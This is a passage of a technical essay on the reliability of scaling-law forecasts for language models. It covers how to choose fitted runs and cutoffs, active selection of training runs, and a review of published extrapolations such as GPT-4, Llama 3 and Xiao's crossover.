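Choshen and colleagues collected training losses for 485 published models from more than 40 families, including Pythia and Meta's OPT, and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to them. In each family they held out the largest models and fitted the longer law for parameters and tokens to the rest. They averaged each law's relative error over checkpoints from late in the held-out models' training.

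Their noise floor of about 4% is based partly on the variation between repeated runs and partly on published design comparisons. They found no widely adopted design change whose supporters had reported a smaller difference. For a forecaster, 4% is large because, under the hypothetical law from the first section, 4% of the loss at 10²³ FLOPs is about 0.09, or half the drop in loss between 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOPs.

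Choshen and colleagues accept a still looser error of 20% for comparing designs. When they forecast without a scaling law, by assuming that the large model would do no better than the smaller ones, the average error was 18%. A law with a 20% error could still rank two designs correctly if both forecasts err in the same direction.

### Dropping the start of training

A checkpoint saved partway through a run gives the fit another data point without another training run. Choshen and colleagues found that fits using checkpoints from most of training predicted the large models better than fits using only the end. The earliest checkpoints made predictions worse, because the loss often spikes or rises early in training. With them in the fit, the error for OPT and Pythia exceeded 15%. Dropping checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens reduced it to 4–10%. Dropping fewer gave noisier results, and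 dropping more made little difference.

A minimum of 10 billion tokens removes the start of every run but keeps the smallest models in the fit, because the equivalent compute cutoff rises with model size. By the 6ND rule, it is 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for a model of 70 million parameters and 4 × 10²⁰ for one of 6.9 billion. This minimum suits models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, however, a model of 500 million parameters finishes training at 10 billion tokens, so the cutoff would remove it and every smaller model. A proportional cutoff makes more sense for shorter runs, and discarding about the first 10% of checkpoints was often enough in the published model families.

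The learning rate is still high when checkpoints are saved, a weakness that Choshen and colleagues assumed was negligible. A forecaster with enough compute should probably add a short decay phase to each checkpoint, as Lourie and colleagues did.

### A few large models or many small ones

Models closer in size to the target generally gave better forecasts, but the effect was weak and irregular. The four smallest models were enough to keep the error below 10% in the GPT, Gopher and OPT families. In Pythia, the smallest models predicted poorly, while the others did about equally well, even for a target 34 times larger than the largest model in the fit.

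Forecast error grows most clearly with distance from the target in fits to a single OPT model, with the coefficients for model size taken from another study. The target had 175 billion parameters.

| Model in the fit | Target size divided by model size | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7 billion | 20 | 37% |
| 13 billion | 13 | 25% |
| 30 billion | 6 | 15% |

The four smallest OPT models together forecast the same target better than the 30-billion-parameter model did alone. These figures come from one family and from fits with borrowed coefficients, so they don't give a general rate at which error grows. Choshen and colleagues couldn't combine the families into one curve because the published models cover such different ranges.

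Adding a larger model sometimes made the forecast worse. For example, Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model had an unusual loss, and fits that included it were less accurate. The researchers tried to detect such models by cross-validation, leaving out one model size at a time and predicting it from the others. This failed badly because, when a size was hard to predict, the problem was usually in the remaining models. In 58% of cases, removing the hard-to-predict size gave the worst possible forecast of the real target.

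They recommend training more models, so that one bad run affects the fit less. They consider five models safe, and prefer five different sizes to repeated runs of one size. But each of those models supplies many checkpoints. The law has five coefficients, so five final losses alone would leave no extra data to reveal a bad run.

### Varying the tokens per parameter

The five-coefficient law also needs runs that differ in how long they train for their size. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why. If every run has k tokens per parameter and the exponents α and β are equal, the law becomes

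L = E + (A + B/k^α) / N^α

The runs then determine only the sum in brackets. If k = 20 and α = 0.3, for example, a law with A = 400 and B = 400 predicts the same loss at every model size as one with A = 200 and B = 891. For a model with 1 billion parameters, both predict a loss 1.12 above the irreducible loss. At 200 tokens per parameter, the first predicts 0.96 above it and the second 0.76. More runs at 20 tokens per parameter would not show which law is right.

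When the exponents differ slightly, the runs can in principle separate A from B, but only if the losses are measured very precisely. Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters to test different designs. Designs that didn't tie the number of tokens to model size beat one with twelve fixed token-to-parameter ratios in 97.3% of comparisons on held-out runs. They also checked whether 24 published designs had enough variation, and 13 didn't. The Allen Institute's ladder, with ratios from 20 to 200, had about half the required spread. Most of the failures were moderate, so the fits can still be useful even though they determine the split between the two terms poorly.

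Fitting runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters is fine when the target has the same ratio, because you then need only the sum in brackets to make the forecast. Apple's main fit meets this condition, with about 20 tokens per parameter in both the fitted and the test runs.

### Choosing each run by its effect on the forecast

All this advice fixes the runs in advance. In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li and colleagues choose them one at a time, with a method called SL² (for "Scaling Laws, Spend Less"). The forecaster supplies a formula, a list of possible runs with their costs, and the large configurations to forecast. The method then works as follows:

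1. Train the cheapest runs on the list, about two and a half for each coefficient in the formula.
2. Fit the formula from 64 starting points. Group the solutions that make similar forecasts for the target, and give more weight to groups that fit the data better.
3. For every run not yet trained, estimate how much its result would reduce the uncertainty of the target forecast. This covers both the noise around each solution and the disagreement between solutions.
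4. Divide that reduction by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4.
5. Train the run with the highest score, add its result to the data, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

A run that uses 100 times as much compute as another must reduce the uncertainty roughly 6.3 times as much to get the same score, because of the exponent in step 4. Choosing a run takes about a second of computation on the largest task, which is trivial compared with training one.

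The researchers tested SL² on existing results from eight kinds of scaling problem, with 65 formulas in total, and compared it with five other ways of choosing runs. The problems include vocabulary size, mixtures of training data, repeated data, and the choice of learning rate and batch size. The table averages the published R² scores on the target runs over the eight problems. R² falls below 0 when a forecast is worse than guessing the average of the measured values.

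| How the next run is chosen | 1% of the budget | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Cheapest first | −0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| At random, favouring cheap runs | −0.32 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| To pin down the coefficients (D-optimal) | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| To pin down the target forecast (V-optimal) | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

A fit to every run on the list scored 0.71, so SL² did better with about a tenth of the training compute. The one-tenth share applies to six of the tasks. On data mixtures and sparsity, where the runs differ less in compute, the three columns stand for 20%, 35% and 50% of the training compute.

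Most of the gain comes from choosing runs to improve the forecast. Switching from the D-optimal rule to the V-optimal one raises the final score by 0.16. SL² also considers several solutions, which raises the score by another 0.02. The V-optimal rule is simpler than SL² and would work nearly as well at these budgets.

SL² tends to select runs of varied sizes. It starts with the runs that need the least compute, which usually use well under 0.1% of the compute for the full list, and then adds compute-heavy ones when they would be informative enough about the target. Fits to only the half of the runs that used less compute averaged 0.32, and fits to only the other half averaged 0.61. Removing the compute penalty lowered SL²'s score at the 1% budget from 0.27 to −0.35, because a few compute-heavy runs used up the budget. Dividing by the full compute lowered its score at the 10% budget from 0.79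 to 0.68.

The fits to the higher-compute half of the runs also directly test a high minimum compute cutoff. Dropping the lower-compute half clearly helped on three tasks, clearly hurt on three, and made almost no difference on the other two, one of which treats every run as using the same compute. It hurt on the task closest to an ordinary loss forecast, which predicts loss from parameters and tokens. The score on that task was 0.91 with all the runs, 0.79 with the higher-compute half, and 0.93 with the runs SL² picked.

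All of these tests replayed finished experiments. The method also relies on the formula it is given, and Li and colleagues warn that the method may be less reliable if performance changes abruptly at a scale beyond the small runs.

Another way to save compute is to start many models and stop the less promising ones early. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026) did this in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* and saved up to 98.7% of the compute. They decide which models to stop by predicting each model's later loss, because current loss alone would favour small models, which improve sooner and level off sooner.

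In *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026) start with low-compute runs and raise the upper cutoff one step at a time, using predicted losses for configurations they haven't trained. With 1% of the compute, their forecasts at 10²⁹ FLOPs differed from the full fit's by an average of 1.6%. Nobody has trained a model at that scale, so the 1.6% measures agreement between the two fits, not accuracy.

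### Dividing the tuning budget between sizes

A run in these studies may represent a whole search over training settings. Small models need the longest searches, but each of their training runs uses very little compute. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

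They derive a rule for dividing the search between sizes. It combines each size's weight wⱼ in the forecast with the tuning error left after M settings, which shrinks as M^(−2/γ) for γ effective hyperparameters. The best division is the one where an extra unit of compute would reduce the forecast's error equally at every size. The number of settings to try at size j is then

Mⱼ = (2|wⱼ|Gⱼ / (γⱼλcⱼ))^(γⱼ/(γⱼ+2))

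Here cⱼ is the compute used by one run, Gⱼ is the scale of the tuning error, and λ is a constant that makes the total compute equal the budget. The rule gives more runs to sizes that need little compute per run and to sizes whose errors strongly affect the forecast.

Their example has four model sizes, with each run using four times as much compute as one at the size below, and a target one step above the largest. This matches models of about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters and a target of 67 million. The last two columns apply the rule to a budget equal to the compute of about 940 of the smallest runs, assuming that losses vary over the same range at every size.

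| Size | Cost of one run | Weight in the forecast | γ | Settings to try | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 89 | 9% |
| 8 million | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | less than 1% |
| 17 million | 16 | 0.5 | 1 | 13 | 22% |
| 34 million | 64 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 68% |

Most of the runs are at the smallest size, but the largest size uses most of the compute. The 8-million-parameter size gets one run because its weight is exactly zero at this distance.

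That single run would be a mistake in most real fits, because the weights were calculated as if the irreducible loss were known. If the fit has to estimate it, the weights on the four losses become 0.57, −1.11, −0.45 and 1.99 under the hypothetical law from the first section, and the 8-million-parameter size matters more than any except the largest. A forecaster should calculate the weights for the formula being fitted. Lourie and colleagues leave testing the rule to future work.

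### Checking a fit by raising the lower cutoff

However carefully a forecaster chooses the runs, some of the small ones may still lie off the curve. Apple's sweep can't reveal this, because it moved the upper cutoff and changed the test set each time. A better check moves only the lower cutoff:

1. Set aside the test runs, and keep both them and the upper cutoff fixed throughout.
2. Fit the formula to all the remaining runs and record its forecast for the test runs.
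3. Remove the runs at the lowest compute budget, whatever their scores, and fit again.
4. Repeat until only one or two more budgets remain than the formula has coefficients.
5. Compare the changes in the forecast with the changes that noise alone would cause.

The next two tables show invented data for two model families. Each family has six runs, plus a seventh at 10²³ FLOPs that is held out as the test.

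| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss, family A | Loss, family B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3.60 | 5.19 |
| 10¹⁷ | 3.25 | 4.06 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.01 | 3.40 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.79 | 2.99 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.63 | 2.73 |
| 10²¹ | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| 10²³ (test) | 2.32 | 2.33 |

Suppose the forecaster knows that the irreducible loss is 2, so each fit is a straight line with two coefficients.

| Lower cutoff (FLOPs) | Runs in the fit | Forecast, family A | Forecast, family B | Typical change from noise since the first row |
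|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 6 | 2.314 | 2.257 | – |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 | 2.316 | 2.275 | 0.002 |
| 10¹⁸ | 4 | 2.313 | 2.291 | 0.004 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3 | 2.317 | 2.304 | 0.006 |

The last column assumes independent noise of 1% of the reducible loss in every run. It relies on the fact that when one least-squares fit uses a subset of another's runs, the variance of the difference between the two forecasts equals the difference between their variances.

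Raising the minimum compute budget changes family A's forecast by no more than noise would explain, so the forecaster can keep all six runs, which gives the least noisy forecast. Family B's forecast rises with each increase in the minimum, by 0.047 in total, about eight times the typical change from noise. Its small runs have extra loss that fades with scale, which makes the fitted line too steep. At the highest minimum these runs allow, the forecast is still rising and still below the measured loss, so no minimum in this range is high enough. A better forecast for family B would need larger runs, better-tuned small runs or a different formula.

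A forecaster who picks the cutoff whose forecast comes closest to the test run has used that run to choose the fit. Measuring the error fairly then requires another held-out run.

Drift can occur even when the small runs are sound. If family A's run at 10²¹ FLOPs had a loss of 2.52 instead of 2.50, its forecasts would climb from 2.324 to 2.340 as small runs are dropped, because each removal gives the largest run more weight. The numerical search can also cause drift. When Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the five-coefficient law to the Llama 3 runs, a search from 32 starting points found a better fit than one from 3,125. Each refit should therefore use many starting points, and the forecaster should check that a different set gives the same answer.

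*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports a check of this kind on real data from one long reinforcement-learning run of an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours, starting at 0, 1,500 or 5,000 hours. The estimated ceiling was 0.645 each time, and the steepness coefficient stayed between 1.67 and 1.70. Raising the upper cutoff to 100,000 hours had a larger effect, increasing the ceiling to 0.655 and reducing the steepness to 1.56, though the researchers consider these changes within their margin of error.

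A forecast that stops changing from one cutoff to the next can still be wrong, because each refit returns only one of the curves that match its runs. A forecaster can look for the other curves at each cutoff, as Mlodozeniec and Frei did, and report the range of forecasts from those curves alongside the best fit.

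## Long extrapolations that held and others that failed

Developers can check a forecast only by training the larger model, and few can afford to. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss and some of its programming results before the model had finished training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast a benchmark score for its largest Llama 3 model. Few published tests have extrapolated as far as these two.

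Academic groups have tested shorter extrapolations and reported them in more detail. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, forecast both loss and average benchmark error, and Uslu and colleagues forecast the losses of their particle-physics models. Some forecasts failed over much shorter extrapolations. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, extrapolated two training recipes to predict which would work better at scale. Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, did the same for models that predict one column of a table from the others.

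| Forecast | Runs in the fit (FLOPs) | Extrapolation factor | Quantity predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not published | at least 10,000 | loss on OpenAI's own code | no figure given, small on the chart |
| GPT-4 | not published | at least 1,000 | log pass rate on HumanEval problems | no figure given, too optimistic on the easiest problems |
| Llama 3 405B | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² | 3,800 | ARC-Challenge accuracy | slightly too low |
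| Gadre and colleagues | about 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10¹⁹ | 280 and 370 | loss | 0.7% for both targets |
| Gadre and colleagues | about 10¹⁶ to 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 24 and 32 | average error rate on 17 tasks | 0.05% and 3.6% |
| Uslu and colleagues | up to 3 × 10¹⁸ | 5 to 113 | loss | at most 0.66% |
| Xiao, modified recipe | up to 4 × 10¹⁹ | failed before 10 | loss | left the curve near 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Xiao, base recipe | up to 4 × 10¹⁹ | failed before 30 | loss | left the curve near 10²¹ |
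| Hog and colleagues | up to 10¹⁶ | 10 | loss on synthetic tables | 0.1% |
| Hog and colleagues | up to 10¹⁶ | 10 | loss on real tables | 6.5% |

Each extrapolation factor here is the target's compute divided by that of the largest run in the fit. Gadre and colleagues instead divide by the total compute of all the fitted runs, which gives 300 for loss and 20 for benchmark error.

Error grew with extrapolation distance in the single-model OPT fits, but distance explains little of the difference in error between these studies. The largest percentage error in the table comes from a tenfold extrapolation, and in the particle-physics study the largest error was on the nearest target.

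### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI fitted the basic law to smaller models trained by the same method as GPT-4, then used it to forecast GPT-4's loss on a dataset taken from its internal codebase and kept out of the training data. On the published chart, GPT-4 lies almost exactly on the curve, which shows that a 10,000-fold extrapolation can work. But OpenAI gave no numerical error and withheld GPT-4's training compute, so the result doesn't show how many FLOPs the small runs needed.

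The programming forecast used a formula close to Apple's direct power law:

−mean(log pass rate) = α / Cᵏ

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. Apple takes the logarithm of the whole benchmark score, while OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem and then averaged the results. For example, if a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 1%, its average pass rate is 45.5%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 9.5%. Because OpenAI forecast the average of the logarithms, it didn't forecast GPT-4's HumanEval score, which was 67%.

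OpenAI also limited the forecast to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts, because very low pass rates are hard to measure. This avoids the trouble with scores near chance, but it excludes the problems on which a large model might improve most. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The chart covers only the third-easiest group. According to OpenAI, the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

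For some tasks, extrapolating from small models predicted the wrong direction of change. Accuracy fell with model size in earlier models on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest to find problems on which larger models do worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### What Llama 3's forecast borrowed from larger models

Meta forecast benchmark accuracy in two stages. It trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, found the best model size at each compute budget, and fitted a straight line relating those models' training compute to their loss on the correct benchmark answers. It then fitted a logistic curve relating that loss to accuracy.

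The first stage used models trained with at most 10²² FLOPs, but the second also included Meta's older Llama 2 models, the largest of which used 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs according to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). So the loss forecast extrapolated compute by a factor of 3,800, while the score curve was fitted to data that included a model with about 1/45 of the target's compute. A developer without large older models couldn't fit the score curve this way. The Llama 2 models also had a different tokenizer and data mixture, which could have shifted the curve, although this apparently did little harm on this benchmark.

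Meta shows its forecast for only one benchmark, ARC-Challenge. Llama 3's score on it may have been easier to forecast than the 7B model's score that the Allen Institute's ladder missed by more than 10 points. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on ARC-Challenge in 2023. If Llama 3 was in that range, the logistic curve was nearly flat at the target, and even a poor loss forecast would have changed the predicted score very little.

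### Loss, averages and single tasks

The experiments by Gadre and colleagues allow a fairer comparison between quantities, because the same large models test all of them. For loss, they rewrote the longer law in terms of compute and M, the number of tokens per parameter:

L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) / C^η

When the number of tokens per parameter (M) is fixed, this law reduces to the basic one. Its four coefficients were fitted to just five runs, four with 20 tokens per parameter and one with 320. Its loss forecasts were within 0.7% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter and for a 1.4-billion-parameter model with 640.

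To arrive at those five runs, the researchers searched 435 small configurations, discarded the ones that used between 5.2 × 10¹⁶ and 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs because their losses fell below the general trend, and picked four that followed the trend closely. This removed the middle of the fitting window but left both cutoffs unchanged. They also checked the four configurations against models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters trained on another data mixture, so the test at 20 tokens per parameter was probably not completely blind.

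For benchmarks, they added a second stage, in which the average error rate approaches a ceiling ε as loss rises:

Error rate = ε − k e^(−γL)

They fitted ε, k and γ to the same runs plus a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The table gives the relative errors in the predicted error rates of three 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different text collection.

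| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

Errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average, but not enough to explain an error of only 0.05%. If 17 tasks had independent errors of 20% each, the average would still be off by about 5%. Fitting the average directly helps because it is smoother than the individual task scores. Some of the remaining accuracy is luck, since 0.05% is the smallest of three errors, the largest of which is 2.94%. The selection of tasks also helps, because the researchers kept only the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one model of 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance.

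Removing the 1.4-billion-parameter run from the score stage raised the error of the RedPajama benchmark forecast from 0.05% to 10.64%, as the extrapolation factor to the same target rose from 24 to about 280. With the largest run capped at that lower level, the loss forecast for the same model was still within 0.7%. This is the clearest evidence in the group that forecasting a benchmark average requires more compute in the fit than forecasting loss does.

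### A crossover in the wrong place

Developers often want to know which of two methods will be better at scale, but even an accurate loss forecast may not be precise enough to tell them. Xiao compared a base recipe with one that had a different activation function, wider internal layers, four times the weight decay and normalized gradients. The modified recipe was better in small models. Xiao trained five models with each recipe, up to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and fitted the basic law to each set.

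The two predicted curves crossed between 4 × 10²¹ and 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs. In the real runs, the base recipe overtook the modified one between 2 × 10²⁰ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, at roughly a twentieth of the predicted compute. A developer who relied on the forecast to plan a run of 10²¹ FLOPs would have picked the worse recipe.

A very small error in loss is enough to misplace a crossover this badly. Suppose one design's loss is 2 + (C/10¹⁸)^(−0.1) and another's is 2 + 0.93(C/10¹⁸)^(−0.09). The second design starts out better, and the first overtakes it at 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. If the forecaster's curve for the second design is 0.012 too low throughout, about half a percent of the loss, the predicted crossover moves to 4.4 × 10²² FLOPs, 31 times higher. The crossover moves this far because the curves are nearly parallel where they meet.

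A small percentage error in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute because much of the loss is irreducible. Under the hypothetical law from the first section, lowering the loss at 10²³ FLOPs by 1% takes 2.1 times as much compute. A forecast within 1% can therefore miss a difference between two methods that is equivalent to half the training compute.

Fitting three coefficients to five runs leaves plenty of room for noise, but Xiao's recipes may also have stopped following their curves for a real reason. Xiao couldn't find the cause and suggests that the learning-rate formula may need to change when gradients are normalized. The cause was clear in a simpler case, where Xiao compared a constant learning rate with one inversely proportional to network width. Their losses were almost identical up to a width of 1,024, but beyond that the shrinking rate was better by a growing margin.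 The small runs contained almost no information about the difference, so neither a better scaling-law formula nor a different minimum compute budget would have revealed it.

Tests on small models do sometimes rank methods correctly. Zhong (2026), in *Predictable Scaling*, tested changes to two recommendation models and ranked the useful ones correctly with 79–88% less compute. The simplest predictions, taken directly from the small versions, were as accurate as the variation between repeated full-scale runs allows. Savings of that size suggest extrapolations of only about five to eight times, well short of the point where Xiao's base recipe deviated from its fitted curve. Xiao's modified recipe, however, deviated from its own curve at about seven or eight times.

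### The same runs, judged on synthetic and real tables

Hog and colleagues trained their tabular models only on artificial tables, then tested them on artificial and real ones. They fitted the basic law to the best result at each compute level among 6,075 runs of up to 10¹⁶ FLOPs. They also trained another 45 configurations at 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

| Quantity | R² on fitted runs | Predicted at 10¹⁷ FLOPs | Measured |
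|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on synthetic tables | 0.997 | 0.769 | 0.770 |
| Loss on real tables | 0.986 | 0.289 | 0.309 |
| ROC AUC on real tables | 0.991 | 0.873 | 0.877 |

ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, with 1 as a perfect score. On the same real tables, loss was higher than forecast, while ranking was slightly better than forecast. All three curves fitted the small runs closely, so the closeness of fit was little help in predicting which forecast would fail.

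Hog and colleagues examined whether choosing configurations on too few datasets could explain the forecast error. The configuration that does best on a few datasets owes some of its advantage to luck, so it does worse on a dataset that wasn't used to choose it. For loss, this gap shrank to the size of the ordinary fitting error once they used eight datasets. They had 21 real datasets, so selection probably doesn't explain most of the error. The search at 10¹⁷ FLOPs was also smaller than the searches at lower budgets and may have missed the best configuration, but its result on synthetic data matched the forecast almost exactly. The relation between synthetic and real tables may change with scale. If so, a law for real-world loss needs larger runs than one for synthetic loss.

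### Which loss formulas survive a sparser grid

Some extrapolations fail because of the formula used in the fit. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, Zhao and Ren fitted a power law with no irreducible loss to small models and extrapolated it to a 12-billion-parameter model. The predicted loss on LAMBADA was 0.50 too low. Adding an irreducible loss term cut the average error on the held-out models from 22% to 6%.

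Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argue that the longer law has a different flaw. It adds a term for parameters to a term for tokens, so the benefit of more data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Their formula raises the sum to a power:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)ᵏ + E

When k is 1, this formula is the same as the longer law. On their two main sets of runs, the best k was between 0.31 and 0.45, so increasing model size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the gains from increasing each alone.

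They compared the formulas on two sets of runs. On the public Farseer set, they fitted 302 runs and held out seven larger ones with up to 25 billion parameters. On their own SK-Grid, they tested the formulas on three distant runs of about 10²² FLOPs. They also fitted each formula to a sparse, L-shaped part of each grid, which contains small models trained for many different lengths and larger models trained only briefly. This removes the runs with the most compute and keeps the smallest ones, which cut total compute by a factor of ten on the Farseer set and about five on SK-Grid.

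The next table gives the average relative error on the distant test runs. The third formula, also called Farseer, lets the data term depend on model size.

| Formula | Coefficients | Farseer set, full grid | Farseer set, sparse | SK-Grid, full grid | SK-Grid, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer law | 5 | 2.46% | 9.82% | 5.17% | 14.63% |
| Skaling | 6 | 2.31% | 1.51% | 0.70% | 1.15% |
| Farseer | 9 | 2.43% | 2.37% | 3.98% | 4.64% |

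The longer law lost most of its accuracy on both sets when the runs were removed. Skaling became slightly less accurate on SK-Grid and more accurate on the Farseer set, and the Farseer formula barely changed. The differences for Skaling and the Farseer formula are no larger than the variation between repeated fits, so Skaling's improvement may not be real.

A small example shows why the longer law depends on the missing runs. In any additive formula, the loss of a large model trained for a long time equals the loss of the large model trained briefly, plus that of a small model trained for a long time, minus that of the small model trained briefly. Suppose the true law has k = 0.4 and E = 1, and that scaling up either size or data cuts its term from 1 to 0.1. The small, brief run has a loss of 2.32, and scaling up only one of them lowers it to 2.04. The additive formula then predicts 2.04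 + 2.04 − 2.32 = 1.76 for scaling up both, but the true value is 1.53. On a full grid, runs with both a fairly large model and fairly long training pull the fit toward the right answer, but the sparse grid has no such runs.

The longer law had an R² of 0.995 on held-out runs inside the full Farseer grid, so testing it within the range of the data would not have revealed the problem. On the original Chinchilla runs, however, k was close to 1 and the two laws were about equally accurate. The extra exponent also leaves the irreducible loss, E, uncertain. On the full Farseer grid, the estimate of E fell from 0.45 under the longer law to 0.03 under Skaling. Videau and colleagues explain that k and E can offset each other until the loss begins to level off.

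A forecaster who keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed may not need any of these formulas. In a separate test, Videau and colleagues held out the eight runs with the most compute at each of 14 ratios. For ratios between 10 and 40, the basic law fitted separately at each ratio had an average error of 0.77%, compared with 0.88% for Skaling and 3.47% for the longer law.

### Which forecasts reach the public

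A list of published successes overstates how often forecasts succeed. If a company forecasts eight benchmarks and each forecast has an independent 30% chance of landing very close, the chance that at least one does is 94%, and the company can publish only that one. Nothing suggests that Meta chose ARC-Challenge this way, but readers can't rule it out from a single benchmark. Nor can they rule it out for the one group of HumanEval problems that OpenAI plotted, although OpenAI did describe the other groups and mention the miss.

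OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped that this would become a common goal. Companies have since released more measurements, but these aren't forecasts. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. Extending the earlier trend by date would have given a badly wrong forecast, but this isn't evidence against scaling laws, which relate loss to compute rather than to date.

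Anthropic followed with its own loss curve in December. Jared Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such data. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Outsiders can't tell from curves of measured losses over time what either company had expected before each run.

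According to Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, the Marin project registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before launching a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for any one token. By the 6ND rule, counting only active parameters, 10²³ FLOPs is enough to train the model on about a trillion tokens. The run finished below the registered loss, which is good for the model but still an error in the forecast. Because the team registered a single number without an interval, outsiders can't tell from it how large an error the team had expected.
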